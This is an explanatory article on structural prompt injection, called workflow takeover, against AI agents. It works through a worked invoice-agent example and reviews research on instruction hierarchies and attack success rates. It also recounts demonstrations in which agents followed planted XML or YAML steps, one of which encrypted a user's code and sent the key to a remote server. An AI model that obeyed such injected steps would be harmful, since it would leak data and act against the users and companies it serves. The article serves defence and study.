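# Workflow takeover through structured markup: how AI agents come to obey injected XML or YAML, and how to prevent it

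## How an agent's prompt is put together

Workflow takeover is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop of choosing an action, reading the result, and choosing again. Many agents follow instructions that list the steps of a job in a structured format such as XML, YAML or JSON. In a workflow takeover, an outsider puts text that imitates this structure somewhere the agent will read it, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries out the planted steps as if they were part of its own job. To understand why this can work, we need to know what the model gets as input and who wrote each part of it.

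A language model only takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as the model and harness together, and examines twelve harnesses, including the programming agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The context is all the text that the harness gives the model at one step. The model itself retains nothing between steps, so it has to do without anything missing from the context.

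### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles supplier invoices. At first the context holds only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the available tools and how the agent should behave. When an employee types a request to process this morning's invoice, the harness appends the request and sends the whole context to the model.

The model answers with a tool call. This is a short piece of text, often in JSON, that names a tool and gives its arguments: here, a tool for reading invoices and an invoice number. The harness recognises the call, perhaps checks it against a list of permissions or asks the employee to confirm it, and runs the tool. It appends the result to the context and sends everything to the model again, now one invoice longer. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another call. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026),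 in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the same cycle for agents in general, and Li and colleagues write it as two formulas:

T_i = M(C_i ; 𝒯)

C_{i+1} = C_i ∪ exec(T_i ; E)

In round i, the model M gets the context C_i and the set of available tools 𝒯 and picks the tool calls T_i. The harness runs these calls in the environment E, which may be a file system, a mail server or the web, and adds the results to the context for the next round.

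The security problem arises in the second formula, because whatever the environment returns becomes part of the input to the next choice. After a single turn, a supplier with no account on the company's systems has written some of the text the model will use to choose its next action. Besides tool results, the harnesses that Li and colleagues studied load memory files, configuration, descriptions of third-party tools, directory listings and recent commit messages from a code repository, and products differ in how much authority they give to each.

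### Roles and what they promise

The harness divides the context into messages and labels each one with a role, such as system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application, not the model, sets this label, which indicates where the message came from and how much weight the model should give its instructions.

OpenAI sets out the intended ranking in its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts "root" rules at the top. These come only from the Spec itself, and no message can override them. Below them come system messages, which OpenAI writes, then messages from the application's developer, then messages from the user, and finally default guidelines that are easily overridden. Tool messages have no authority, and neither do the model's own earlier messages or text that a higher-ranking message merely quotes or marks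 as untrusted. The model may therefore use the invoice as information but should not follow instructions in it.

Content that has no authority of its own gains some when a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to it, and agents that run on workflow files depend on this exception. If the employee writes "follow the steps in our invoice workflow", the steps in that file gain authority, even though the file reaches the model as a tool result, just like the invoice. The model then has to identify which text in its context is the file the employee meant.

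OpenAI still uses this ranking. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026, organised around five values. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Anthropic and Google rank roles similarly, but each has four roles where OpenAI has five.

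Providers train their models to respect the ranking of roles, but training produces only a tendency. The ranking is therefore weaker than access control, such as an operating system denying a program access to a file, which works every time. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and experiments have found models misjudging a text's role because of how it sounds.

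Roles are also coarse, because one tool message can mix data that warrants very different levels of trust. Choi and colleagues point out that in an email, the mail service generates the sender field, while whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body. They call the first kind trusted data, meaning data that the tool or the harness produces by its own logic, and the second kind untrusted data. Both arrive under the same role, separated only by punctuation.

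### Reserved tokens and ordinary tags

Delimiters are the characters that show where one part of a text ends and another begins. An agent's context contains two kinds, which differ in who can write them.

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Model providers reserve a few entries in that vocabulary, called special tokens, for marking structure. A chat template specifies how to arrange messages with them. OpenAI (2025) lists seven special tokens for harmony, the chat template of its open-weight gpt-oss models. One opens a message, another separates the header, which includes the role, from the content, and a third closes the message. Two more label the message's channel and the data type of a tool call. The last two mark where the application should stop generating, either because the model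 has finished its answer or because it has requested a tool call.

OpenAI's guide gives the example of a user asking about the weather in San Francisco. The model produces a message addressed to the weather function, with the city in a JSON object, and ends it with the special token for a tool call. The application stops generating there and runs the function. It then adds a message with the function's name as its role and the weather (sunny, 20 degrees) as its content, and the model continues from the longer text.

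Ordinary tags, unlike special tokens, are plain text. A harness may put a file's text between opening and closing "document" tags, or list past tool calls in XML. The model receives these tags as a run of everyday tokens, such as an angle bracket, a word and another angle bracket, and anyone who can type can produce the same run. Outside text cannot produce a special token as long as the harness encodes all outside text as ordinary characters, because even an exact copy of the token's written form then becomes different numbers. This protection covers only the boundaries that the chat template marks.

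Much of the structure an agent relies on is inside those boundaries. Choi and colleagues distinguish three levels of this structure, all marked with ordinary characters in their example format. Tags separate each tool call from its result, braces separate items within a result, such as two emails, and colons and quotation marks separate a field's name from its value.

### A workflow for invoices

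A workflow definition is a structured description of the steps that an agent is to carry out. For the invoice agent it might look like this, in YAML, a format that marks structure with indentation, colons and dashes:

```yaml
workflow: process_invoice
steps:
  - id: read
    tool: read_invoice
    save_as: invoice
  - id: match
    tool: find_purchase_order
    input: invoice.order_number
    save_as: order
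  - id: review
    tool: queue_for_approval
    input: [invoice, order]
    approver: accounts_payable
```

The agent reads the invoice, looks up the purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered), and puts both in a queue for someone in accounts. A person, not the agent, makes any payment after reviewing them.

Widely used agents already work from files similar to this one. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and that several dozen products have since adopted. A skill is a folder whose main file starts with a short YAML header containing a name and a description, followed by plain-language instructions for the agent. The harness loads the header first and loads the instructions only if the model selects the skill as relevant to the request.

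An earlier mechanism, the ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024, was much stricter. Each plugin came with a manifest that listed its operations and the type of every parameter, and the model could call nothing outside that list. Few developers adopted it. Writing a manifest required programming skill, and a manifest could not hold a procedure with many steps. Skills solved both problems by replacing the typed interface with prose, but Li, Wu and colleagues rank the loss of any structural boundary between instructions and data among the most serious weaknesses of skills. The invoice workflow above falls between the two designs, and whether its structure constrains the agent depends on what reads it.

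### Two readers of the same file

A parser is a program that reads a format by exact rules. Given the workflow above, a YAML parser returns the same list of three steps, with their fields, every time. If the file breaks the rules of YAML, the parser reports an error. Once the notes field of an invoice is a string in the program's memory, it stays a string, even if a supplier has filled it with dashes, colons and indented lines. A conventional workflow program would run the parser's three steps in order, and nothing in the notes could add another step.

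The model may instead read the file itself, as tokens, and infer from them that there are three steps and what each requires. It would probably do this just as well if a colon were missing, or if the file were rewritten in XML or as a paragraph of English. Companies use models for this sort of work largely because of that tolerance, since suppliers lay out their invoices in many different ways. But the model also has to infer that the workflow has exactly three steps and that the rest of the context is material to work on, because no fixed rule establishes either.

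A parser and a model can interpret the same text differently. Choi and colleagues note that an attack on a parser needs delimiters that match the format exactly. A model, however, may treat a delimiter as structure even if every parser would reject it or read it as plain text. A harness often parses a file to check that it is well formed, then pastes it into the model's context. This check shows that the file is valid YAML, but not how the model will interpret it.

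The same gap exists in the model's output. A developer can put a schema (a formal description of the fields the answer should have) in the prompt. According to OpenAI's guide to harmony, this will influence the model but does not guarantee that the answer fits the schema. To guarantee a fit, the developer has to enforce the schema in code during generation, so that the model can only pick tokens the schema allows.

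### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker changes what an agent does by planting text in outside content that the agent reads. The threat model that Choi and colleagues share with earlier work assumes that the agent, its tools and the services it contacts are not malicious and work as designed. The attacker cannot change the system prompt or the user's request, and can only write something that a tool will later fetch, such as an email, a product review or a comment on a software project.

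*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example that involves no tools. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to that system hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it.

Choi and colleagues put the idea in a formula. Let I stand for the instructions in the context, D for the data, and A for the attacker's text, which arrives as part of the data. In slightly simplified notation, an injection of the best-known kind succeeds when

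LLM(I, D + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D)

In one kind of attack, the model treats the attacker's text as instructions and responds almost as if it had been placed among them. In a second kind, the model mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data, such as a sender field or the record of an earlier tool call. The agent still does the job the user asked for, but relies on false information. Both kinds work because the context combines material with different levels of trust and nothing enforces the boundaries within it.

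### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is a similar problem that has been around for nearly thirty years. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into it, a visitor can enter characters that end the input early, and the database will read what follows as part of the command. By David C's account, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

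The main fix for SQL injection was the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with placeholders and sends the values separately. The database parses the command before it handles the values, so no value can change the command, whatever characters it contains, and the programmer doesn't have to predict what an attack might look like.

A model's context has no such gaps. The instruction to match an invoice and the text of the invoice must both go into one sequence of tokens, because the model can only work on what is in that sequence. It uses all of the tokens in the same way, to predict the next one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and warns that engineers who assume otherwise will rely on the wrong defences.

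Roles and special tokens mark a difference between instructions and data, and providers train models to act on it. David C grants that such measures help; even XML tags around outside text can make an attack harder. But a mark that a model has learned to respect most of the time is weaker than a separate channel. He advises expecting the model to be fooled sometimes and using ordinary code to limit what it can do when that happens.

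Ordinary code can also restore some of the separation outside the model. In the invoice workflow, the lines that begin with `save_as` let a program store the invoice in a variable and pass it from tool to tool without showing its text to the model that chooses the tools. That model therefore cannot follow steps planted in the invoice, but it also cannot make decisions that depend on what the invoice says.

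## What workflow takeover is and what has been shown

When a model that chooses which tools to use also reads invoices, a supplier can try to influence its choices. One way is semantic injection, which works through what the text says, such as a plausible request in the notes field. Workflow takeover is a form of structural injection, in which the injected text imitates the format of trusted parts of the context.

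Tomer Wetzler, a security researcher, described takeovers of this kind in *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents*, a Zenity Labs blog post of 6 November 2025. Zenity Labs is the research group of Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. Wetzler coined "data-structure injection" for attacks that exploit how models fill in structured data, and presents them as going beyond traditional prompt injection, which manipulates meaning. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection attacks, instead classifies text disguised as JSON, YAML or XML as "structural spoofing", one of several kinds of prompt injection.

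### Three variants

Wetzler divides data-structure injection into schema exploitation, argument exploitation and workflow exploitation. The invoice agent could suffer any of them.

In schema exploitation, the model fills in extra fields of a tool's schema. Suppose the tool that queues an invoice for approval accepts an optional comment to the approver, which the company's workflow never uses. If an invoice contains a half-completed record with a place for that comment, the model may complete the record and submit it with the comment. The agent has then called the right tool but included content that nobody at the company asked for.

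Argument exploitation uses a tool argument that contains more than the tool expects. The purchase-order tool, for example, expects an order number. If the model passes an order number with extra text attached, and the tool pastes the whole value into a database command, the database may execute the extra text. This is ordinary SQL injection delivered through a model, and it can succeed even if the model has interpreted its task correctly.

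Wetzler calls workflow takeover "workflow exploitation." The injected markup adds steps to the agent's workflow or replaces it, and the agent carries out a sequence the attacker wrote.

Conventional checks work best against the first two. Code that enforces a schema will reject a field the tool never declared, and a parameterised query makes an overlong order number harmless. A takeover can pass both checks because every planted step may be a valid call to a tool the agent is allowed to use, with arguments of the right type, and only the sequence is wrong. To detect this, the harness needs its own record of the steps the company authorised.

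### The invoice agent under attack

In one version of the agent, the model reads the workflow file and works through its steps. An employee asks it to process the morning's invoices according to "our invoice workflow". The agent has the three tools in that workflow, and it can also send email because it answers suppliers' questions.

One invoice has a notes section laid out like a workflow definition. One of the steps is to email the matching purchase order to an outside address. The reading tool returns the invoice, and the harness appends it to the context as it would any other invoice. The context now contains two texts that look like workflow definitions, and the model has to work out which one the employee meant it to follow.

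The model should treat the notes as odd content in an invoice and go on to look up the purchase order. If it follows them instead, it calls the email tool after the lookup. The harness checks that the tool exists, the arguments are well formed and the agent has permission to send email. The call passes, so the harness sends the message. The company's approval step doesn't stop the planted email because it covers only payments.

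### Model failure and software failure

In this example, the model makes the mistake and the harness fails to stop it. No parser reads the notes, so the planted markup does not have to be valid YAML.

Software can also fail when the model has not misjudged anything. Some harnesses might search a document, or the model's output, for a workflow block and run the steps in it. If the code does not check where the block came from, it will run a supplier's steps as well as the company's. This may happen even if the model only quoted the supplier's notes in a summary.

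Li and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied use XML tags in the model's input to show where each component of the context begins and ends, and how to use it. They also found that agents define a second set of tags and instruct the model to put certain outputs inside them. If the model misreads the input tags, that is a model failure. The software can also fail if its code acts on any text between the output tags, since the model may have copied that text from outside.

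Wetzler writes of workflow exploitation, "Once parsed, the agent treats the injected XML as authoritative." "Parsed" could mean that a program processed the XML or, loosely, that the model read it. A defender has to know which, because a stricter parser will not stop a model from choosing the wrong steps, and better training will not fix code that runs any workflow it finds. A defender can usually tell from the logs. If the model issued a tool call for the unauthorised step, it accepted the plan, and if the step ran without such a call, the software started it.

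### The next-token explanation

A language model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one of the likely ones. According to Wetzler, data-structure injection works because a partly completed structure concentrates the probability on very few tokens. Dozens of words could come next in an English sentence about an invoice, but when a JSON record breaks off after `"currency": "`, nearly all the probability falls on a few codes such as EUR and USD. Someone who writes the start of a structure therefore has considerable influence over how the model continues it.

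The standard measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads is its entropy:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x. Entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability, so Wetzler's hypothesis predicts lower entropy after a structured prompt than after a plain one with the same meaning.

In a later post, Zenity Labs' *Enabling Safety in AI Agents via Choice Architecture*, Wetzler set out to test the hypothesis with 15 malicious requests, each written once as JSON and once as plain text. The post gives no entropies. Instead, Wetzler compared the model's next-token probabilities for the two versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

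D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

This measures how much two distributions differ. The average was 8.14, with a spread of 8.64, and on average the two versions shared only about half of their five most likely tokens. Wetzler concludes that structure "collapses" the distribution, but a large divergence does not imply a narrow distribution. If the plain version gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the JSON version reverses them, the divergence is about 1.76 using natural logarithms. Yet both distributions have the same entropy, about 0.33, so neither is narrower than the other.

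The statistical test does not help either. Wetzler reports a p-value of 0.003, which matches a test of whether the average divergence differs from zero. Divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so almost any rewording of a prompt would pass with enough examples. A harmless request written as JSON would presumably also lead to different next tokens than the same request in English. Wetzler also found clear differences between the internal activations for JSON and plain versions in all 32 layers of one small open model, Llama-3-8B, but again did not test a harmless request in both formats for comparison.

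Narrowing may still be real, and it would explain schema exploitation well, since there the outside text leaves a gap for the model to fill. It explains less about workflow takeover, because a planted workflow can be complete. An agent's harness also closes the tool result before the model begins its own message, so the model is not simply continuing the supplier's text. It is still unclear why, at the start of a new message, the model chooses a call from the supplier's steps instead of the company's.

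*SoK* attributes the attack's success to where the text appears to come from. Training teaches models to trust certain formats, so they give some of that trust to outside text in the same format. This explanation fits the invoice example better, because the model there mistakes whose workflow it is reading. Both effects could occur in the same attack, with the format making the planted steps look official and then making the arguments of each call easy to complete.

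Neither explains how an email gets sent, because a tool call, however probable, remains text until the harness runs it. Wetzler acknowledges that completions become exploitable when the tool-calling layer executes them without strict validation. The mitigations in the first post, such as enforcing schemas and isolating context, are mostly changes to the software around the model.

### Zenity's demonstrations and tests

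In the first post, Wetzler reports proofs of concept on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and demonstrates an attack in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on the model Grok. The agent read a README file (a software project's introductory document) from an outside repository, then encrypted the user's code and sent the decryption key to a remote server without alerting the user. The attack text reached the agent through a file it had fetched, so this is an indirect prompt injection with a harmful result in a commercial product.

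The demonstration is weaker evidence that structure was the cause. People often ask coding agents to follow the setup instructions in a README, so the same steps in ordinary prose might have worked just as well, and Wetzler does not report testing this. For the wider tests, Wetzler built artificial schemas for common tools, asked several models to complete the missing values and measured how often the completions were unsafe, but the post does not include the figures. Wetzler also reproduced attacks in two controlled environments, GitHub Codespaces and Microsoft's Power Platform, but gives no success rates for them.

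Zenity Labs published two follow-up posts by Wetzler, on 11 November and 3 December 2025. The November post, *Modeling LLMs via Structured Self-Modeling (SSM)*, comes closest to isolating the effect of format. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite refused Wetzler's plain-language requests for malicious content but complied when the requests came inside a data structure. This suggests that structure can weaken a model's refusals. But the models received the requests directly and only had to produce text, so they never had to distinguish a third party's instructions from their user's. The percentages in the post (90% for GPT-4o, 70% for Claude and 60% for Gemini) are the share of cases in which each model correctly predicted whether it would comply, not attack success rates.

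The December post is the fullest of the three write-ups and the only one to describe tests of malicious workflows in any detail. Wetzler made more than 7,000 calls to models ranging from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The post counts eleven models, but its list contains nine distinct ones, some reached through two interfaces. Some workflow tests imitated a software build pipeline, in which the model reads a workflow and decides what to do, and gave it no ordinary tools. Others gave the model several tools to coordinate, as a business automation platform would.

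The experiment was designed mainly to test a defence that Zenity calls Safe Harbor. It gives the model an extra tool, described as the safe choice, which the model can call instead of continuing with something harmful. Wetzler reports that this reduced the risk by 70% on average in the pipeline setting, with no false alarms. In the setting with several tools, it reduced the risk by more than 95%, but the model raised a false alarm on about 20% of harmless tasks.

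These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often the attacks worked originally. A 95% reduction could take an attack from succeeding every time to one time in twenty, or from one time in fifty to one in a thousand. In its announcement, *safe harbor an open source abort mission button for your ai agent*, Zenity instead reports that Safe Harbor blocked more than 90% of malicious workflows in its dataset. That can be consistent with a 70% reduction. If models already stopped 80% of attacks unaided, stopping 70% of the rest would bring the total to 94%. But the text of neither post gives the unaided rate for workflows, which is needed to check whether the figures agree.

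The December post does give one unaided rate, in a smaller experiment about why the defence works:

| Tools available to the model | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|
| Dangerous tools only | 80.0% |
| Dangerous tools and a neutral extra tool | 81.3% |
| Dangerous tools and the safe tool | 98.7% |

Without help, about one attack in five succeeded against the model. The percentages could come from as few as 75 attempts per row, in which case the neutral tool prevented one additional attack. The comparison supports Wetzler's view that the safe tool's description matters, not just the presence of another option. But it probably provides little evidence about takeovers. Wetzler lists as a limitation that multi-step workflows were not tested, which cannot be true of the main experiment but may well be true of this one. Wetzler also notes that no attacker tried to adapt to the defence and that, depending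 on the model, it prevented anywhere from none to all of the attacks.

Wetzler also ran 800 conventional prompt injections against four leading models, 200 on each, and none succeeded. The system prompt told the model always to answer with the word "SAFE", and an attack counted as successful if the model produced harmful content instead. An agent that has to read an invoice and act on it faces a harder problem, because it cannot ignore the input. The results therefore don't show that structural attacks work where semantic ones no longer do.

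Zenity has a commercial stake in these findings. Zenity (2025) announced Safe Harbor in a press release on 4 December, one day after the third post, together with new features of its paid security platform. *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised the money in August 2026 to protect agents while they run. Such a stake is common in security research and does not make the results wrong. Wetzler published the code for the December experiments and invited feedback on them. The demonstrations show that attacks of this type can work on real products, but they give no basis for estimating how often.

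### A data field treated as a task

Dominik Schwarz, an independent researcher whose paper shows no connection to Zenity, found a related behaviour. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 ways in which a language model or the system around it can treat text as more authoritative than it should. In one experiment, Schwarz gave models a valid JSON schema in which a string field described something that could be built, and the models started to implement it.

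Schwarz used the same protocol throughout the benchmark. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2 ran with their providers' default settings, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, ran offline. Schwarz collected the data between 20 August and 10 September 2025. Each trial began in a fresh session so that earlier conversations could not affect it. Experiments with a single exchange generally had 100 trials per model, and those with several exchanges had 50.

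The benchmark's most relevant measure is "interpretation escalation output". A response counts if the model goes beyond describing a sensitive request and produces working code or a concrete plan that a person could carry out. Vague pseudocode and refusals do not count. Two reviewers independently labelled at least a fifth of the trials in each experiment. In most experiments, Schwarz automatically recorded a second measure, "policy-override behavior", whenever the first was positive, so it is not separate confirmation there.

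Samples of this size can show that a behaviour recurs, which was Schwarz's stated aim, but they give only a rough estimate of how often. If a model escalated in half of its trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60% with 100 trials, and from about 37% to 63% with 50.

The schema experiment supports one link in the account of workflow takeover: a model can treat the content of a data field as a task, even when the surrounding format is valid and marks it as data. The models had no tools, and Schwarz never ran any of the code they produced, so the experiment did not test the later links, where a harness executes or blocks what the model produces. The models also received the schema directly as input, whereas the invoice agent has to recognise that the steps it reads came from a supplier.

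## How wording and structure make injected text look authoritative

In Schwarz's experiment, models started to build what a data field described. Either the description or the schema around it may have prompted them, but the experiment could not separate the two effects.

Semantic injection would work through wording, and structural injection through format. A supplier could write in the notes field that the auditors need a copy of the purchase order and ask the agent to email it, or could format the same request as a step in a workflow definition. The written request has to persuade the agent, but the workflow step can work if the agent mistakes it for something the company wrote.

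If these channels are separate, changing only the format of an injection should change how often it succeeds. The model should also process tags differently from wording, so that no wording could have the effect of a tag. Experiments support the first prediction much better than the second.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Role labels affect a model's behaviour only because training links them to particular behaviour, and some of that link forms unintentionally. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of privilege escalation in agent harnesses, points out that the assistant almost always obeys the system prompt in ordinary training conversations. A model that only learns the statistics of those conversations will therefore give system text more weight than tool output.

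Providers also strengthen the link deliberately. In 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on a ranking of roles, which they called the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, write the ranking as a rule. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses, and take the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If C_i is the set of responses that the instructions of role i allow, then

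B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if this leaves at least one response

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

Each role's instructions narrow the set of responses that higher-ranked roles allow. If they would rule out every remaining response, the model ignores them. Suppose the developer forbids sending purchase orders outside the company, and an invoice contains an instruction to email one to the supplier. No response satisfies both instructions, so the model follows the developer's and ignores the one in the invoice.

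But if the developer never mentioned email, nothing conflicts, and on a literal reading of the formula the model should follow the supplier's step. Workflow takeover can exploit this because planted steps can add to a job without contradicting any part of it. OpenAI's Model Spec is stricter because it gives tool messages no authority. A model trained only on conflicting instructions may learn the formula's weaker rule.

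Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, with reinforcement learning. Each task pairs a simple high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, with a lower-ranking message that another model writes to attack the current version of GPT-5-Mini. A short Python program then checks whether the response still obeys the higher-ranking instruction. In some tasks, a harmless request only looks forbidden, so the model cannot do well by refusing everything.

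After training, average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On a fixed internal set of injections against agents it rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The model also became better at resisting a family of attacks that insert a fake system message, although it had not been trained on them. Its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%, as did a score for users' preferences, from 46% to 40%.

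People who could revise their attacks did better than the fixed set. OpenAI paid 127 red-teamers to attack tasks from the training set's 19 types. Those who succeeded against a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510. The red-teamers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own responses for violations. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the trained one. These tasks were mostly about keeping secrets or respecting output rules, so the 11.7% is not an estimate for an agent that reads invoices, but it does show that attackers who adapt can still succeed against a model with a perfect score on fixed attacks.

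Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that frontier models still often follow lower-ranking instructions over higher-ranking ones. Their method, V-Steer, intervenes after training. It looks for attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) in which lower-ranking text dominates, then amplifies the stored contribution of the higher-ranking text and weakens that of the conflicting text. In controlled tests of role conflict, compliance with the higher-ranking instruction rose from under 18% to as much as 92%. A company that only rents access to a model cannot use V-Steer, because it requires editing the model's internal values.

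### Reserved delimiters

The role ranking helps only if the model can tell where each role's text begins and ends. Chen, Piet and colleagues introduced StruQ in 2024 to address this. In StruQ, ordinary software puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the input, marks the parts with reserved tokens, and removes any copies of those tokens from the data. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on examples in which the data contained stray instructions and the correct response ignored them.

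SecAlign (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) changed the second step, which trains the model. It pairs each training input that contains an injection with two responses, one that does the intended job and one that follows the injection, and trains the model to prefer the first. Software can guarantee that an invoice never contains the real delimiter, but whether the model ignores a workflow between the delimiters depends on what it has learned.

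According to Guo and colleagues, Wu and colleagues proposed another approach in 2024: learning a numerical signal for each role and adding it to the model's representation of every token in that role's text. A supplier cannot forge this signal because it has no written form, but the model still has to learn how much weight to give the signal relative to everything else in the text.

Two papers from 2026 extend these methods to more levels and better training data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* defines five levels, from the platform's rules down to data and tool outputs, and trains a model on the ten possible pairs of levels. The model is still trained to follow both instructions when they are compatible. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* builds its training pairs from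 conflicting text-processing instructions and computes both responses in Python, so neither depends on a model's judgment. Its training examples cover English system and user messages, so the training would have to generalize for a model to resist a planted step in a tool result.

Fixed labels also limit how finely a model can rank its sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five tiers from the chat formats used in training, and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to more. The invoice agent might need to distinguish the company's workflow file, an employee's request, a manager's email, a supplier's email and the supplier's attachment, but several of these arrive under the tool label.

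### OpenAI's rule for quoted YAML, JSON and XML

Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, quoted text and anything in YAML, JSON, XML or a dedicated block for untrusted text have no authority by default, whichever message contains them. The same applies to file attachments and images.

Under this rule, imitating a workflow's markup should not help an attacker, because markup is a sign that text is quoted. The rule also covers the defender's own files. The invoice workflow is written in YAML, so even inside the developer's message it has no authority without an unquoted instruction to follow it.

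A developer can give pasted text authority over some things and not others. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer pastes in a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences include ending each response with a thank-you and granting any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should add the thank-you and refuse the discount.

Users can also delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to implement a feature expects it to follow the project's README and its AGENTS file, which contains instructions for agents. OpenAI wants the model to follow such instructions when they are clearly intended and low in risk, ignore those clearly unrelated to the task, and ask the user about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. An AGENTS file in the current project deserves more trust than a text file in a downloads folder,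 and a random web page deserves none. Even explicit delegation has limits. In another example, a user tells the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added a step that disables two-factor authentication. The model should check with the user before making any of the changes.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a nearly identical version of this rule from the first edition of 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the October 2025 revision clarified implicit delegation to tool outputs, and the entries for the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to it. Mowshowitz also found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version, so the rule on quoted markup very probably still applies.

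The Model Spec describes intended behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually writes the document to be up to three months ahead of its models and avoids details such as internal token formats. The rule on quoted text therefore does not specify how a model recognises such text. OpenAI advises developers without access to untrusted-text blocks to use JSON, XML or YAML for outside data. JSON and XML require escaping, which means rewriting characters such as quotation marks so that they cannot end the field. Escaping lets a parser tell where the field ends, but a model may still treat an escaped workflow as one to follow.

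### The same words in a different format

Testing whether format has an effect of its own requires keeping the words the same and changing what surrounds them. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) does this with two public benchmarks in which the attack reaches the agent through a tool result. InjecAgent contains attacks that cause direct harm or steal data, and the parts of AgentDojo used in the study cover Slack, travel booking and banking. *ChatInject* compares plain-text injections with versions that imitate the model's normal conversation format. Some injections consist of a single instruction, and others add an invented conversation that leads up to it.

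The main comparison used six models with public chat formats: Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok-2. Their average attack success rates were:

| Injection | Benchmark | Plain text | Imitated chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | InjecAgent | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Single instruction | AgentDojo | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| Invented conversation | InjecAgent | 7.7% | 52.3% |
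| Invented conversation | AgentDojo | 20.0% | 39.0% |

The paper's main result for such injections, a rise from 13.8% to 45.6%, is the average of the two conversation rows. The plain-text conversations already named the speaker of each turn, so the imitated format had an effect beyond naming the speakers.

The averages combine very different results across models. For single instructions on InjecAgent, attack success rose from zero to 57.3% against GLM-4.5 but only from 16.5% to 17.7% against Grok-2. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Grok-2's chat format, which lacks strong role delimiters. Models with short, explicit delimiters, such as GLM-4.5 and Qwen3, tended to show larger increases. If that explanation is right, forged role labels work because models are trained to respect real ones.

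Some of the effect may come from harnesses that fail to encode outside text as ordinary characters, so that an imitated delimiter becomes a real special token. But the attacks still worked when the tags didn't exactly match the real ones, and on closed models whose chat formats are not public, so a resemblance was apparently enough. According to *When Context Gets Root*, the Phantom study produced similar role confusion through retrieved content in February 2026.

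### Reading a role from inside the model

ChatInject supports the first prediction, that format changes the success rate when the words stay fixed. The second prediction concerns whether tags and phrasing have separate effects inside the model or the same one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) introduces a way to measure this, called a role probe.

In ordinary conversations, a message's role and style go together. User messages have user tags and also read like requests, so a classifier that learned from them might respond to either. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking web text that was not written as conversation and placing identical passages inside each of five role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally for each token, and trained a linear classifier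 to predict the role from them. Such a classifier takes a weighted sum of the activations for each role and turns the results into probabilities. For a token t with activations h_t, the score for the user role is

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the traces that the tags left, not what users typically sound like.

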